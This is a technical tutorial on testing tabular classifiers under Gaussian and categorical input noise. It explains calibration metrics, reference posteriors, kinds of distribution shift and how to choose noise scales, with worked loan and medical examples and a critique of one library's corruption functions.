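# Testing Classifiers on Tabular Data with Gaussian and Categorical Noise: Calibration and Out-of-Distribution Behaviour

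## What the noise test is and the terms it uses

A noise test measures how a trained classifier behaves when its inputs contain random errors. This version uses tabular data, where each row is one case, such as a borrower or patient, and each column holds one attribute, either a number or one of a fixed set of categories. The tester adds random amounts from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) to the numerical columns and randomly changes some values in the categorical ones. The tester then compares the classifier's predicted classes and probabilities before and after these changes.

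For example, a bank might use a classifier to predict whether loan applicants will repay. One row in the test set describes an applicant with an income of 42,000 and the employment status "salaried", and its label is "repaid". The classifier gives this applicant an 86% probability of repaying. The tester then adds a randomly drawn error of −8,300 to the income, reducing it to 33,700, and a second random draw changes "salaried" to "self-employed". The label stays the same. For the altered row, the classifier predicts a 71% probability of repayment.

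That drop proves little by itself. Had the error been +8,300, the probability might reasonably have risen, since the classifier receives only the recorded income. The test therefore uses averages over many rows. It checks whether accuracy falls as the noise gets stronger, and whether confidence, the probability the classifier gives to the class it predicts, falls along with accuracy. It also checks whether the classifier's uncertainty rises on rows unlike its training data.

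The noised copy is the test set with noise applied to its inputs and its labels left unchanged. The noise level sets the strength of the noise, as a standard deviation for numerical columns and a replacement probability for categorical ones. The replacement probability is the chance that a value is redrawn. Because a redraw may return the same value, the change rate (the share of values that differ afterwards) is usually lower than the replacement probability. With a replacement probability of 20% and a uniform redraw from four categories, the expected change rate is 15%.

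The classifier is frozen, meaning the tester trains it on clean data and does not refit or recalibrate it for the test. A tabular foundation model, such as TabPFN or TabICL, is a pretrained model that takes a labelled table as context and predicts new rows without being trained on that table. For these models, the tester must keep the context clean and add noise only to the rows to be predicted. Papastergios and Gounaris (2025), in *Out in the Wild*, call this arrangement "perfect context" and compare it with one in which errors enter both parts.

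### Calibration and how to score it

A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. Formally, P(prediction correct | confidence = p) = p for every p. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) calls this condition weaker than full calibration, which requires every class probability to match its frequency. The two conditions can differ even with two classes. Suppose a bank's classifier is right 90% of the time when it predicts repayment with 80% confidence, and 70% of the time when it predicts default with 80% confidence. If the two groups are equally large, the errors cancel and the weaker condition holds at that confidence, but full calibration fails.

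Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by group size. The tester sorts N predictions into bins, with n_b predictions in bin b, and computes

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy in b − mean confidence in b|.

ECE can be computed with different kinds of bins. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) uses bins of equal width, but bins with equal numbers of predictions are also common. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) points out that the original definition of ECE was ambiguous about both the binning and the treatment of multiple classes. An ECE value is hard to compare with others unless the binning is reported with it.

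ECE also has a blind spot. If 70% of a bank's applicants repay, a classifier that gives every applicant a 70% chance of repayment has an ECE near zero and is useless for choosing among them. For this reason Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, report two further scores beside it. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes. For K classes, with p_ik the probability given to class k on row i, and y_ik equal to 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise,

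Brier score = (1/N) Σ_i (1/K) Σ_k (p_ik − y_ik)².

Some software sums over the classes where this formula averages, which doubles the figure for two classes. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the mean of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class:

NLL = −(1/N) Σ_i ln p_i(true class).

NLL and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules, meaning that a classifier gets its best expected score by giving the correct probabilities. A true class with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3 to the NLL sum and one with 0.001 adds 6.9, so a few confident errors can dominate the total. In the Brier score, the squared error on a single probability never exceeds 1. Ovadia and colleagues warn that NLL can overemphasise extreme probabilities and that the Brier score is insensitive to the probabilities of rare events.

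Suppose the bank's classifier makes ten predictions, five at 90% confidence, of which four are right, and five at 60%, of which three are right. ECE is 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.05. For the Brier score, a correct prediction at 90% contributes 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81, while a correct prediction at 60% contributes 0.16 and a wrong one 0.36. These contributions sum to 2.05, and dividing by ten gives a score of 0.205. The table compares these results on clean data with two possible outcomes on the noised copy. In both outcomes, only five of the ten predictions are right. In the middle row, the classifier keeps its old confidences, with three right at 90% and two right at 60%. In the last row, its confidence has dropped to 50% for every prediction.

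| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean rows | 70% | 75% | 0.05 | 0.205 | 0.609 |
| Noised, confidence unchanged | 50% | 75% | 0.25 | 0.305 | 0.869 |
| Noised, confidence 50% everywhere | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.250 | 0.693 |

The Brier score and NLL get worse in both noised cases because the noise destroys information that no classifier can recover. ECE rises only in the case where confidence does not follow accuracy. The clean rows also show a limit of small samples. With five predictions at 90% confidence, the closest possible accuracies are 80% and 100%, so even a perfectly calibrated classifier would show a gap of at least 0.1 in that bin.

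### Two kinds of uncertainty and three kinds of shift

A probability near 50% can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much data there is. For example, among salaried applicants with the same income and debt, some repay and some do not. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little relevant data. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) gives formulas that separate the two in the simplest case. With a flat prior, if s of N comparable applicants repaid, the estimated probability of repayment is m = (s + 1)/(N + 2), with variance m(1 − m)/(N + 3). If 500 of 1,000 comparable applicants repaid, the estimate is 50% with a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points. With no comparable applicants, the estimate is also 50%, but the standard deviation is about 29 points.

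The applicant with 1,000 precedents is a borderline row, which lies near the boundary between classes, where the correct probabilities are close to even. The applicant with none is an out-of-distribution (OOD) row, which the distribution of the training data would rarely or never produce. Noise can create both kinds of row. A modest error in income can move an applicant towards the boundary, while a large one can make the income negative. Noise can also pair the status "retired" with an age of 19. When a classifier gives both kinds of row 50% confidence, that figure can't distinguish them, and many classifiers output no other number that could.

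The tester also cannot assume that an OOD row will get an even probability. Grefsrud and colleagues tried six methods on three synthetic datasets and found all six reasonably well calibrated on ordinary test points, but none of the deep-learning methods gave uncertainties that consistently reflected the lack of evidence far from the training data. They caution against generalising beyond those datasets, but the finding is a good reason to assess behaviour on OOD rows separately from calibration. The usual measure of OOD behaviour is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen OOD row gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen clean row, where 0.5 is chance. Many papers use the same abbreviation for a different measure, how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones.

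Shift is a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it is later used on. Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, as when the bank starts lending to students. Label shift is a change in class frequencies, as when a recession doubles the share of defaults. Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and labels, as when the bank starts counting a loan as defaulted after 60 days without payment instead of 90.

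Adding noise changes the relation between inputs and labels, so it is not covariate shift in the strict sense, which requires that relation to stay the same. Ovadia and colleagues use the term more loosely, to include input corruption. A recorded income of 33,700 in the noised copy could come from a range of true incomes, so the reference posterior (the class probabilities that would be correct for a noised input, given how the noise was made) differs from the correct probabilities for a clean row with the same values.

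### Why testers make the noise themselves

The obvious alternative to adding noise is to test on real data that has shifted, but this requires labels from the new population, which are slow and expensive to get. A bank, for example, learns whether a loan defaulted only months or years after granting it. Public collections such as TableShift, the main benchmark of tables with naturally occurring shifts, cover only a small part of the range of tables in use. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which claims to be the first such evaluation, tested nine models on three TableShift datasets, one for each kind of shift it studied.

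Artificial noise avoids the shortage because testers can add it to any labelled test set. They know the exact strength of the noise and can raise it in steps, which is never possible with real shift. The original labels still apply, so the noised copy needs no new labelling. Anyone with the same data, code and random seed can reproduce that copy, or generate fifty new ones to see how much the results vary. It is disputed whether a classifier that performs well under such noise will also perform well on a new population.

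Adding noise to a row leaves its label unchanged but may remove the evidence for that label. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) shows an image of a handwritten 5 that looks like an 8 once random specks fill its gaps. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for image representations, leaves out the highest level of a standard set of corruptions because the object is often no longer visible. A tester interested only in accuracy may want to stop adding noise before the evidence is lost, but such rows remain useful for testing calibration because the classifier's confidence should be low on them.

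### From images to tables

The test comes from computer vision. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of corruption, including Gaussian noise, blur, fog and snow, to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They applied each type at five severity levels, because a corruption's effect depends on its strength. The corrupted images were meant only for testing, not for training. They aimed to measure average performance under ordinary faults, rather than performance against an adversary who searches for the most damaging change. They measured errors and changed predictions but not predicted probabilities, because models differ in calibration.

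Ovadia and colleagues extended the test to predicted probabilities. They ran image classifiers on 80 corruptions (16 types at five levels). They hoped that as accuracy fell, the predicted probabilities would spread out over the classes, and that a model calibrated on clean data would stay calibrated. They also ran a test on tabular data, which later work on such data seldom mentions. The task was to predict clicks on 37 million online advertisements, described by 13 numerical and 26 categorical columns. They replaced each categorical value, with a fixed probability, by a random new one to imitate categories that appear and disappear over time. Temperature scaling, a correction to the probabilities fitted on clean held-out data, gave a worse Brier score on the altered rows than no correction, so a model that is well calibrated on clean data still needs to be tested on noised data.

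For the numerical half of the test, Ferianc, Bohdal and colleagues (2023) knew of no tabular equivalent of ImageNet-C, so in *Navigating Noise* they made their own set of corruptions for testing classifiers. They added Gaussian or uniform noise to the inputs, multiplied the inputs by it, or set features to zero at random, all at five intensities. They meant these corruptions to represent faults such as instrument errors and missing data.

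No common standard appears to have filled the gap since, and researchers still design their own noise tests. *AdapTable* (2024) uses six corruptions, one of them Gaussian noise with a fixed standard deviation of 0.1. *FlagGAM* (2026) adds noise to a quarter or half of the numerical entries, scaled to half of each column's training standard deviation, and adds none to categorical columns. *Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), on anomaly detection, also scales its Gaussian noise to the training data, but it moves categories into an "unknown" bucket or relabels them at random. A five-point fall in one of these papers therefore isn't comparable to a five-point fall in another. In *Table2Image*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) make the same complaint about reliability studies on tables in general.

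Existing benchmarks measure related properties. TabFSBench varies which columns are available. TabularBench and TabAttackBench use adversarial attacks. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit that also uses them, and reports that even for attacks no universal robustness metric exists. Papastergios and Gounaris released the closest thing to a shared framework, which covers 67 public datasets and injects missing values, scaling errors and swapped categories at rates of 10%, 20% and 40%. But it has no Gaussian noise, and they used it to study TabPFN's internal representations, not its calibration.

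*A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) raised TabPFN-2.5's score for robustness to noise from 9 to 10 out of 10, partly because of the model's results on TabArena, a general performance benchmark, while acknowledging that TabArena does not isolate the effect of noise. To interpret a claim that a tabular model is "robust to noise", readers need to know what noise the claim refers to and where it was added.

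Most of the confusion comes from two other uses of the word "noise". The first is noise added during training as a regulariser, to keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. Ferianc and colleagues trace this practice to experiments with Gaussian input noise in 1991. The second is label noise, which means wrong labels, usually in the training data. *TabICLv2* (2026) tests this under the heading "noise resilience" by replacing up to half of the training labels with random ones.

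## What a well-calibrated classifier should do when its inputs are noised

A tester who measures 86% mean confidence on a noised copy needs to know what the figure should have been to judge whether it is too high, and the reference posterior provides that comparison. It depends on the data and the noise, not on the classifier, and a tester can calculate it exactly for simple synthetic data.

### The reference posterior

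Let x be the clean input, x' the noised input and y the label. The calculation needs three quantities: p(x), how common each clean input is; p(x'|x), how likely the noise is to turn x into x'; and p(y|x), the correct class probabilities for a clean input. The tester adds noise without looking at the label, so x' depends on y only through x. Bayes' rule then gives

p(y|x') = ∫ p(y|x) p(x) p(x'|x) dx / ∫ p(x) p(x'|x) dx.

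p(y|x') is an average of p(y|x) over the clean inputs that could have produced x'. A clean input gets more weight the more common it is and the more likely the noise is to turn it into x'. In *Some Solutions to the Missing Feature Problem in Vision*, Ahmad and Tresp derived this formula for image features that a detector measures unreliably.

Suppose a bank's noised copy shows an income of 33,700, and the noise subtracts 8,300, changes nothing or adds 8,300 with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. The true income is then 42,000, 33,700 or 25,400. Suppose also that incomes of 25,400, 33,700 and 42,000 occur among applicants in the ratio 1:2:3, and that 60%, 70% and 80% of these applicants repay. The reference posterior is the average of these repayment rates with weights of 1 × 0.25, 2 × 0.5 and 3 × 0.25, which is 72.5%. A frozen classifier that is perfect on clean data gives 70%, the correct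 figure for a true income of 33,700. The reference posterior is higher because a recorded 33,700 is three times as likely to be an understated 42,000 as an overstated 25,400. Noise should therefore lower a classifier's confidence on average, but not on every row.

A common shortcut leaves out p(x) and averages over the noise alone, which gives 70% in this example. Ahmad and Tresp point out that this is right only if all clean inputs are equally common. *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing* (Pal and Sulam, 2023) makes the same simplification when analysing a defence against adversarial attacks.

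A classifier that leaves out p(x) can do worse on noisy inputs. Ahmad and Tresp trained three networks to recognise seven hand gestures from the positions of five fingertips, then added uniform noise of up to two standard deviations to randomly chosen features. One network's structure also gave an estimate of p(x). When many features were noisy, that network did significantly better than the other two, although it had the lowest accuracy on clean test data (91.4%, against 92% and 93.3%). Accuracy on clean data was therefore a poor guide to performance under noise. They scored how often the correct class ranked in the top two, so the experiment doesn't measure calibration.

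For categorical columns, the integral becomes a sum over possible true values. Kheirandish, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Deep Learning Classification with Noise in Discrete Inputs*, use this sum to predict the outcome of tuberculosis treatment from smear tests, which detect 64% of positive cases and correctly clear 98% of negative ones. How often a negative result is wrong also depends on how many of the patients tested are truly positive. If 20% are, 8% of negative results are wrong, and if half are, 27% are wrong. To compute the reference posterior for a categorical column, a tester therefore needs the frequencies of its true values as well as the replacement probability.

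With real tables, nobody knows p(x) or p(y|x) exactly. The tester can still check calibration against the labels of the noised copy.

### Why noising is not covariate shift

In the income example, the correct probability of repayment for a recorded income of 33,700 rose from 70% to 72.5%. Strict covariate shift, as defined in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), does not allow such a change.

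The tester doesn't change any labels, so class frequencies stay fixed. Noising isn't label shift, because it spreads out the inputs within each class, and label shift requires their distribution to stay the same. Formally, noising is closest to concept shift, except that the relation between true income and repayment stays the same and only the relation between recorded income and repayment changes.

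Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, prove a similar result for a simpler kind of corruption, in which random values become zero. If nothing marks the affected values, the change is neither covariate shift nor label shift. If each row carries flags showing which values are missing, the change becomes covariate shift, and the best predictor stays the same. A noised copy carries no such flags. In one of their examples, two columns hold the same information, but the first is almost always missing in training and the second is almost always missing in use. The best linear predictor from training relies on the second column, and in use it does no better than always guessing the average outcome. In another example, the best linear predictor from training does worse than guessing the average.

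### A numerical example

The simplest numerical case has one column and two equally common classes. Values in the negative class follow a bell curve with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, written N(−1,1), and values in the positive class follow N(+1,1). The figures below are calculated from these curves, not taken from a published test.

On clean data, the log-odds of the positive class (the logarithm of its probability divided by the other class's probability) are exactly 2x. A value of 1 gives log-odds of 2, or a probability of 88.1%. Gaussian noise with standard deviation s leaves the class means where they were and raises the variance within each class from 1 to 1 + s². The correct log-odds become

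2x' / (1 + s²).

A frozen classifier that is perfect on clean data still gives log-odds of 2x' on the noised input. To correct this, the tester would have to divide the log-odds by 1 + s², which is the temperature that temperature scaling estimates.

Dividing by a positive number never changes the sign of the log-odds, so the frozen classifier still predicts the more likely class on every row, and no other classifier could be more accurate on these rows. Its accuracy is Φ(1/√(1 + s²)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. As s grows, this accuracy falls, but the frozen classifier's average confidence rises.

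| Noise s | Correct temperature | Accuracy | Mean confidence of the frozen classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 81.4% | 84.6% |
| 1 | 2 | 76.0% | 85.9% |
| 2 | 5 | 67.3% | 89.3% |

Mean confidence rises because noise spreads the values outwards and the frozen classifier is more confident further from the boundary. A row that noise pushes well past the boundary gets a confident prediction of the wrong class. The frozen classifier is overconfident at every x' except 0, so on a large test set its ECE equals the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, which is 0.099 at s = 1. When the classes are further apart, noise can lower mean confidence, because it starts near 100% on clean data.

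For a row with x' = 2 and s = 1, the frozen classifier gives 98.2%, the shortcut that ignores p(x) gives 93.2%, and the reference posterior is 88.1%. The first two are too high because they don't correctly account for the clean values that probably produced the 2. *DnNP* (2026) shows that for Gaussian inputs with Gaussian noise, the expected clean value is an average of the prior mean and the recorded value, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. Large recorded values therefore overstate the clean values on average. For s = 1 the weights are equal, so positive rows recorded at 2 had an average clean value of 1.5, and negative rows 0.5.

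Statisticians know this effect from regression. *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics* (2026) cites the classical attenuation factor for linear models, which is the predictor's variance divided by the sum of its variance and the noise variance. The factor 1/(1 + s²) has the same form, but uses the variance within each class instead of the predictor's total variance.

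A single temperature is enough here only because the example is simple. If 70% of rows were positive, the clean log-odds would be 2x + 0.85, and noise should shrink only the first term, but a temperature shrinks both. With several columns, the correct divisor can also differ between columns. For a column with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class, the correct divisor at s = 1 is 5 instead of 2. A frozen classifier that uses both columns gives them the wrong relative weights and may make avoidable classification errors.

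### A categorical example

Suppose a single yes-or-no column matches the label 80% of the time, and both classes are equally common. A perfect classifier predicts the class the column indicates, with 80% confidence. The tester now flips each value with probability 0.2, which is equivalent to redrawing it uniformly from the two values with probability 0.4.

After flipping, the column matches the label if it matched before and didn't flip, or if it didn't match before and did flip. The probability of a match is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Accuracy therefore falls to 68%, and the reference posterior gives 68% on every row. The frozen classifier still gives 80%, so its ECE rises from 0 to 0.12.

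No frozen classifier could do better from this column alone, because "yes" and "no" were both ordinary values in training and a flipped "yes" is identical to a genuine one. Extra columns can help, because a flipped value may be inconsistent with the other columns.

Three such columns might each match the label 80% of the time, independently of the others. On clean data, a perfect classifier gives 98.5% confidence when all three agree and 80% when they split two to one. Its mean confidence and accuracy are both 89.6%. Flipping values with probability 0.2 raises the share of split rows from 48% to 65%. Mean confidence falls to 86.4% without retraining or information about the noise, but accuracy falls much further, to 75.8%.

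### Borderline rows and out-of-distribution rows

Mild noise mostly moves rows a short distance, towards the class boundary or across it. The resulting values are ordinary, but they carry less information about the label, so aleatoric uncertainty should rise. Kartashev, Rubachev and Babenko (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Data Uncertainty in Tabular Deep Learning*, list noisy features as one source of this uncertainty, which they describe as a limit on predictability that does not depend on the model. But Kheirandish and colleagues count input error as epistemic if repeated measurements would reduce it. A noised copy contains only one measurement of each value, so the error is aleatoric in this test.

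Strong noise produces rows unlike any in the training data. In the numerical example, about one clean positive row in 3.5 million has a value above 6, but with s = 2, about 1.3% of positive rows do. A real classifier has no training rows near 6, so its epistemic uncertainty should be high there. The correct probability of the positive class at x' = 6 is still 91.7%, according to the reference posterior, while the formula for clean data gives 99.9994%. A classifier should therefore give an OOD row a high uncertainty score, but not necessarily a probability of 50%.

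The noise level alone doesn't determine which kind of row results. Suppose two columns, each with a standard deviation of 1, have a correlation of 0.95. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 widens the spread of each column by only 12% but makes the typical difference between them about 2.4 times as large. A classifier or detector that checks one column at a time would detect little wrong with the rows, even though many of the combinations never occurred in training. By contrast, flipping the only categorical column in a table never creates a new value, however often the tester does it.

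As noise grows, x' becomes less informative about x, and the average in the reference posterior extends over nearly the whole population. In the limit, the correct probabilities are the class frequencies, which are 50% each in the numerical example but would be 70% for repayment at a bank where 70% of applicants repay. In the numerical example, the correct log-odds are 2x'/(1 + s²). Typical values of x' grow roughly in proportion to s, but the divisor grows with s², so the correct log-odds shrink towards zero. The frozen classifier's log-odds have no such divisor, so its mean confidence climbs towards 100% even as its accuracy falls towards 50%.

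If noise affects only some columns, the correct probabilities approach those based on the remaining columns alone as the noise increases. Ahmad and Tresp treat a missing value as the limit of complete noise. In their example, the one known feature leaves three classes equally likely, so each should get a probability of one third. Replacing the missing value with the column's mean makes the classifier give one of them a probability close to 1.

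### Whether overconfidence on noised rows is a fault

The frozen classifiers in these examples were perfect on clean data but became overconfident on noised data. One could object that this is not a fault, because nothing in their training or inputs indicated that there would be noise.

The evidence supports much of this objection. In *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) simulated medical prediction models whose inputs had different amounts of random error in development and in later use. They measured the calibration slope, the factor by which a model's log-odds must be multiplied to fit the observed outcomes. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. When only the amount of random error increased, a model with one predictor had a median slope of 0.38, equivalent to a temperature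 of about 2.6. The slope returned to 1 when they refitted the model on the noisier data, so the miscalibration came from the mismatch between the two settings rather than from the noise itself. When the later measurements were more precise than the original ones, the slope was about 3.1 and the model was underconfident.

A developer who expects noise can train a classifier to handle it, but a frozen classifier has not had this training. *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* (2014) describes training on data corrupted to match the corruption expected in use. For instance, if a system drops a feature that takes too long to compute, the developer can measure how often this happens and drop the feature at the same rate in training.

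Even with the whole noised copy, a classifier without its labels couldn't determine the correct probabilities. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms*, shows that two different kinds of shift can produce the same distribution of inputs but require different predictions. In the numerical example, the recorded values are more spread out at s = 1. The correct probability at 2 is 88.1% if noise caused the extra spread, but still 98.2% if the population itself became more varied and p(y|x) stayed the same. Distinguishing these cases requires labels or outside knowledge of the measurements.

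The reply to the objection is that noise is unmarked in deployment too. Zhou and colleagues worked with a healthcare provider whose records showed 40.5% of 121,329 adults as vaccinated, when the true figure for the region was between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many had probably received their vaccine outside the hospital system, and nothing in their records marked the omission. Luijken and colleagues describe more routine cases, such as models developed with carefully measured height and blood pressure but then used with self-reported or hurried readings. A doctor or loan officer who acts on a 98% prediction faces the consequences if it is wrong, whether or not the developer could have foreseen the noise.

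Both positions are right, but about different questions. The gap between confidence and accuracy on the noised copy measures how misleading the classifier's probabilities would become if such noise occurred without warning. This risk is worth measuring even if the classifier has no defect. Whether the gap reveals a defect depends on how large it would be for a perfect frozen classifier. In the three-column example, a perfect frozen classifier would have a gap of 10.6 percentage points, so a tested classifier with a gap of 11 points has done about as well as its inputs allowed, while one with a gap of 20 points has a defect. Testers can calculate this baseline only for synthetic data. On real tables, they have to compare several classifiers on the same noised copies.

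A tester can fairly expect more of a classifier when the row itself contains evidence of noise. Contradictory columns should lower its confidence, as they did in the three-column example, and values far outside the training range should raise its uncertainty score. The tester can fairly demand the full reference posterior only if the developer claims that the classifier gives reliable probabilities under noise of a stated type and strength.

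## Adding Gaussian noise to numerical columns

The main decision in noising a numerical column is how large to make the standard deviation of the errors. The usual rule is a multiple s of the column's own standard deviation σ_j:

x'_ij = x_ij + s · σ_j · z_ij.

Here x_ij is the value of column j in row i, and z_ij is a fresh draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If incomes have a standard deviation of 20,000 and s is 0.5, the error of −8,300 in the loan example corresponds to a draw of −0.83.

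### The procedure

1. Set aside the columns that only look numerical, such as postcodes, employment codes and one-hot columns (columns of zeros and ones that mark categories). These need categorical noise.
2. Estimate the scale of each remaining column on the clean training data.
3. Draw an error for every value that is present and add it in the column's original units.
4. Apply the range limits and rounding that the real system applies, or leave them out on purpose, and record the choice.
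5. Recompute any column that the real system calculates from others.
6. Save the noised copy, then run it through the classifier's preprocessing exactly as fitted on the clean training data.

The noise scale comes from the training data because a test set may be small. In a test set of 50 rows, one extreme income could greatly increase the noise added to every income.

Adding noise before preprocessing matters whenever preprocessing does more than subtract a mean and divide by a standard deviation. If a classifier takes the logarithm of income, for example, an error of −8,300 lowers the logarithm by 0.22 for an applicant earning 42,000 but by only 0.03 for one earning 250,000. Noise added after the logarithm would have the same typical size for both applicants, which is a different kind of error. Adding noise in the original units also lets the tester give the same noised copy to classifiers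 that preprocess their inputs differently.

Refitting the preprocessing on the noised copy would undo part of the noise. With s = 1, independent errors double a column's variance, so a refitted standardisation would divide every value by an extra factor of 1.41. The classifier would then receive inputs with their original spread, and the test would understate its overconfidence.

### Choosing the scale

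Setting the noise's standard deviation to s times the column's works well for columns that are roughly bell-shaped, and it makes noise at s = 0.5 comparable for income and age. In a skewed column, however, a few extreme values can dominate the standard deviation. Suppose 99% of incomes follow a bell curve with mean 40,000 and standard deviation 15,000, and the other 1% are all 1,000,000. The standard deviation of the whole column is about 97,000, so noise at s = 0.1 has a standard deviation of about 9,700, almost two thirds of the standard deviation among the 99%.

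Extreme values have little effect on a robust measure of spread, such as the interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles) divided by 1.349. For a Gaussian column, this equals the standard deviation. In the income example, it is about 15,200. But when most values in a column are identical, the interquartile range can be zero, and the column then gets no noise. This happens if 80% of applicants have no missed payments.

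Some errors grow with the value. People who misstate their income, for example, are more likely to be wrong by a percentage, such as 10%, than by a fixed sum. For such columns, the tester can add the noise on a log scale by multiplying each value by e^(s·z), where z is a standard normal draw and s is the standard deviation of the noise on that scale. Positive values then stay positive. The median of the noisy values for a given applicant equals the original value, but their mean is higher by a factor of e^(s²/2), which is a 13% increase at s = 0.5. Zero has no logarithm, so the tester must either leave zeros unchanged or add the noise to log(1 + x). Using log(1 + x) makes the noise depend on whether the column is in dollars or thousands of dollars.

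A measured error is a better basis for the noise level than any of these rules because it ties the noise to something outside the dataset. Repeated readings are enough to estimate it. If the difference between two blood pressure readings of the same patient has a standard deviation of 7 mmHg, and their errors are independent, each reading has an error standard deviation of 7/√2, or about 5 mmHg. The clean data already contain that error, so to imitate hurried readings with an error of 8 mmHg, the tester should add noise with a standard deviation of √(8² − 5²), or about 6.2 mmHg.

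Engineers often state noise as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels. Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026), in *Noise-Response Calibration*, use this scale for tables given to language models, with

noise variance = 10^(−SNR/10) × column variance.

A signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of s = 10^(−SNR/20) times the column's. This gives s = 0.1 at 20 dB, 0.316 at 10 dB and 1 at 0 dB, so a lower ratio means stronger noise. Equal steps in decibels multiply the noise by a constant factor, so going from 20 to 10 dB adds 0.216 standard deviations, while going from 10 to 0 dB adds 0.684. The signal is all of the column's variance, including any part unrelated to the label.

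The documentation of multiaug, a data augmentation package, describes noise set as a fraction of each column's variance, with a default of 0.1. If that fraction gives the variance of the noise, the default corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, and the noise has more than three times the standard deviation of noise set at 0.1 column standard deviations. The table shows the noise standard deviations that "0.1" could mean for three applicants, using a column of incomes between 0 and 250,000 with a standard deviation of 20,000 and a robust spread of 15,000.

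| Meaning of "0.1" | Income 0 | Income 42,000 | Income 250,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × robust spread | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 0.1 × standard deviation | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Noise variance of 0.1 × column variance (10 dB) | 6,300 | 6,300 | 6,300 |
| 0.1 × range | 25,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| 0.1 on a log scale | undefined | about 4,200 | about 25,000 |

A report that gives only "Gaussian noise of 0.1" could therefore refer to noise of 1,500 or 25,000 for the same applicant.

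The noise scale should also be the same for every class. A software library from the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE includes a generator that takes a separate noise standard deviation for each class. Class-specific noise may be useful for other purposes, but it violates the reference posterior's assumption that the noise depends on the label only through the clean input. If defaulters received twice as much noise as other applicants, an implausible income would itself be evidence of default.

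### The tabular corruptions in YAMLE

Testers who prefer existing code can use the open-source framework for machine-learning experiments presented in *YAMLE* (Ferianc and Rodrigues, 2024), which includes corruptions for tabular data modelled on ImageNet-C. Ferianc and colleagues used the same five kinds in *Navigating Noise*: additive Gaussian noise, multiplicative Gaussian noise, additive uniform noise, multiplicative uniform noise, and random zeroing. Each kind has five levels.

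The additive Gaussian function draws an error η with standard deviation c, where c is 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 depending on the level. According to its documentation, the function scales c by the range of the feature. In fact YAMLE multiplies η by the value x itself before adding it:

x' = x + η · x = x · (1 + η).

The multiplicative function multiplies x by a Gaussian draw with mean 1 and standard deviation c, which is equivalent to the additive function. Its values of c are 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2 and 0.3, so multiplicative levels 2, 4 and 5 are identical in distribution to additive levels 1, 2 and 3. The two uniform functions duplicate each other in the same way. A score averaged over all five corruptions therefore gives four fifths of its weight to noise proportional to the value, and none to noise of a constant size.

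At c = 0.1, an income of 42,000 gets noise of 4,200, an income of 250,000 gets 25,000, and an income of zero stays at zero. The documented method, which bases noise on the range, would give all three noise of 25,000.

Proportional noise also depends on where a column's zero lies. At c = 0.1, a temperature of 20 °C gets noise of 2 degrees, but the same temperature recorded as 293 K gets noise of 29 degrees. The year 2015 gets noise of about 200 years. YAMLE adds the corruption before it normalises the data, so the original units determine the size of the noise. It also applies the corruptions to ECG recordings with 140 values each, where the noise vanishes wherever the trace crosses zero.

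Applying the function after standardisation causes a different problem, because the noise then scales with each value's distance from the column mean. A standardised value of 2 receives noise with a standard deviation of 2c, and a value of 0 receives none. Averaged over the column, the noise variance is c², the same as for additive noise with s = c, but most of it falls on rows that were already unusual. In the one-column example with classes centred on −1 and +1, the class boundary is at 0, so the borderline rows get the least noise. Accuracy stays at 84.1% up to c = 0.3 because almost no value changes sign, whereas additive noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 lowers it to 83.1%.

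Gaussian noise is unsuitable for one-hot columns. The zeros stay at zero and each 1 becomes 1 + η, so a row coded (0, 1, 0, 0) might become (0, 1.13, 0, 0), which still clearly identifies the category. Even at c = 0.5, only 16% of the ones fall below 0.5. If the tester standardises the columns first, then for a category that covers 20% of rows, 0 becomes −0.5 and 1 becomes 2. Every row then gets some noise, but rows that belong to the category get four times as much. Truly additive noise would be no better, since it produces rows such as (0.2, 0.8, −0.1, 0.3), which correspond to no category.

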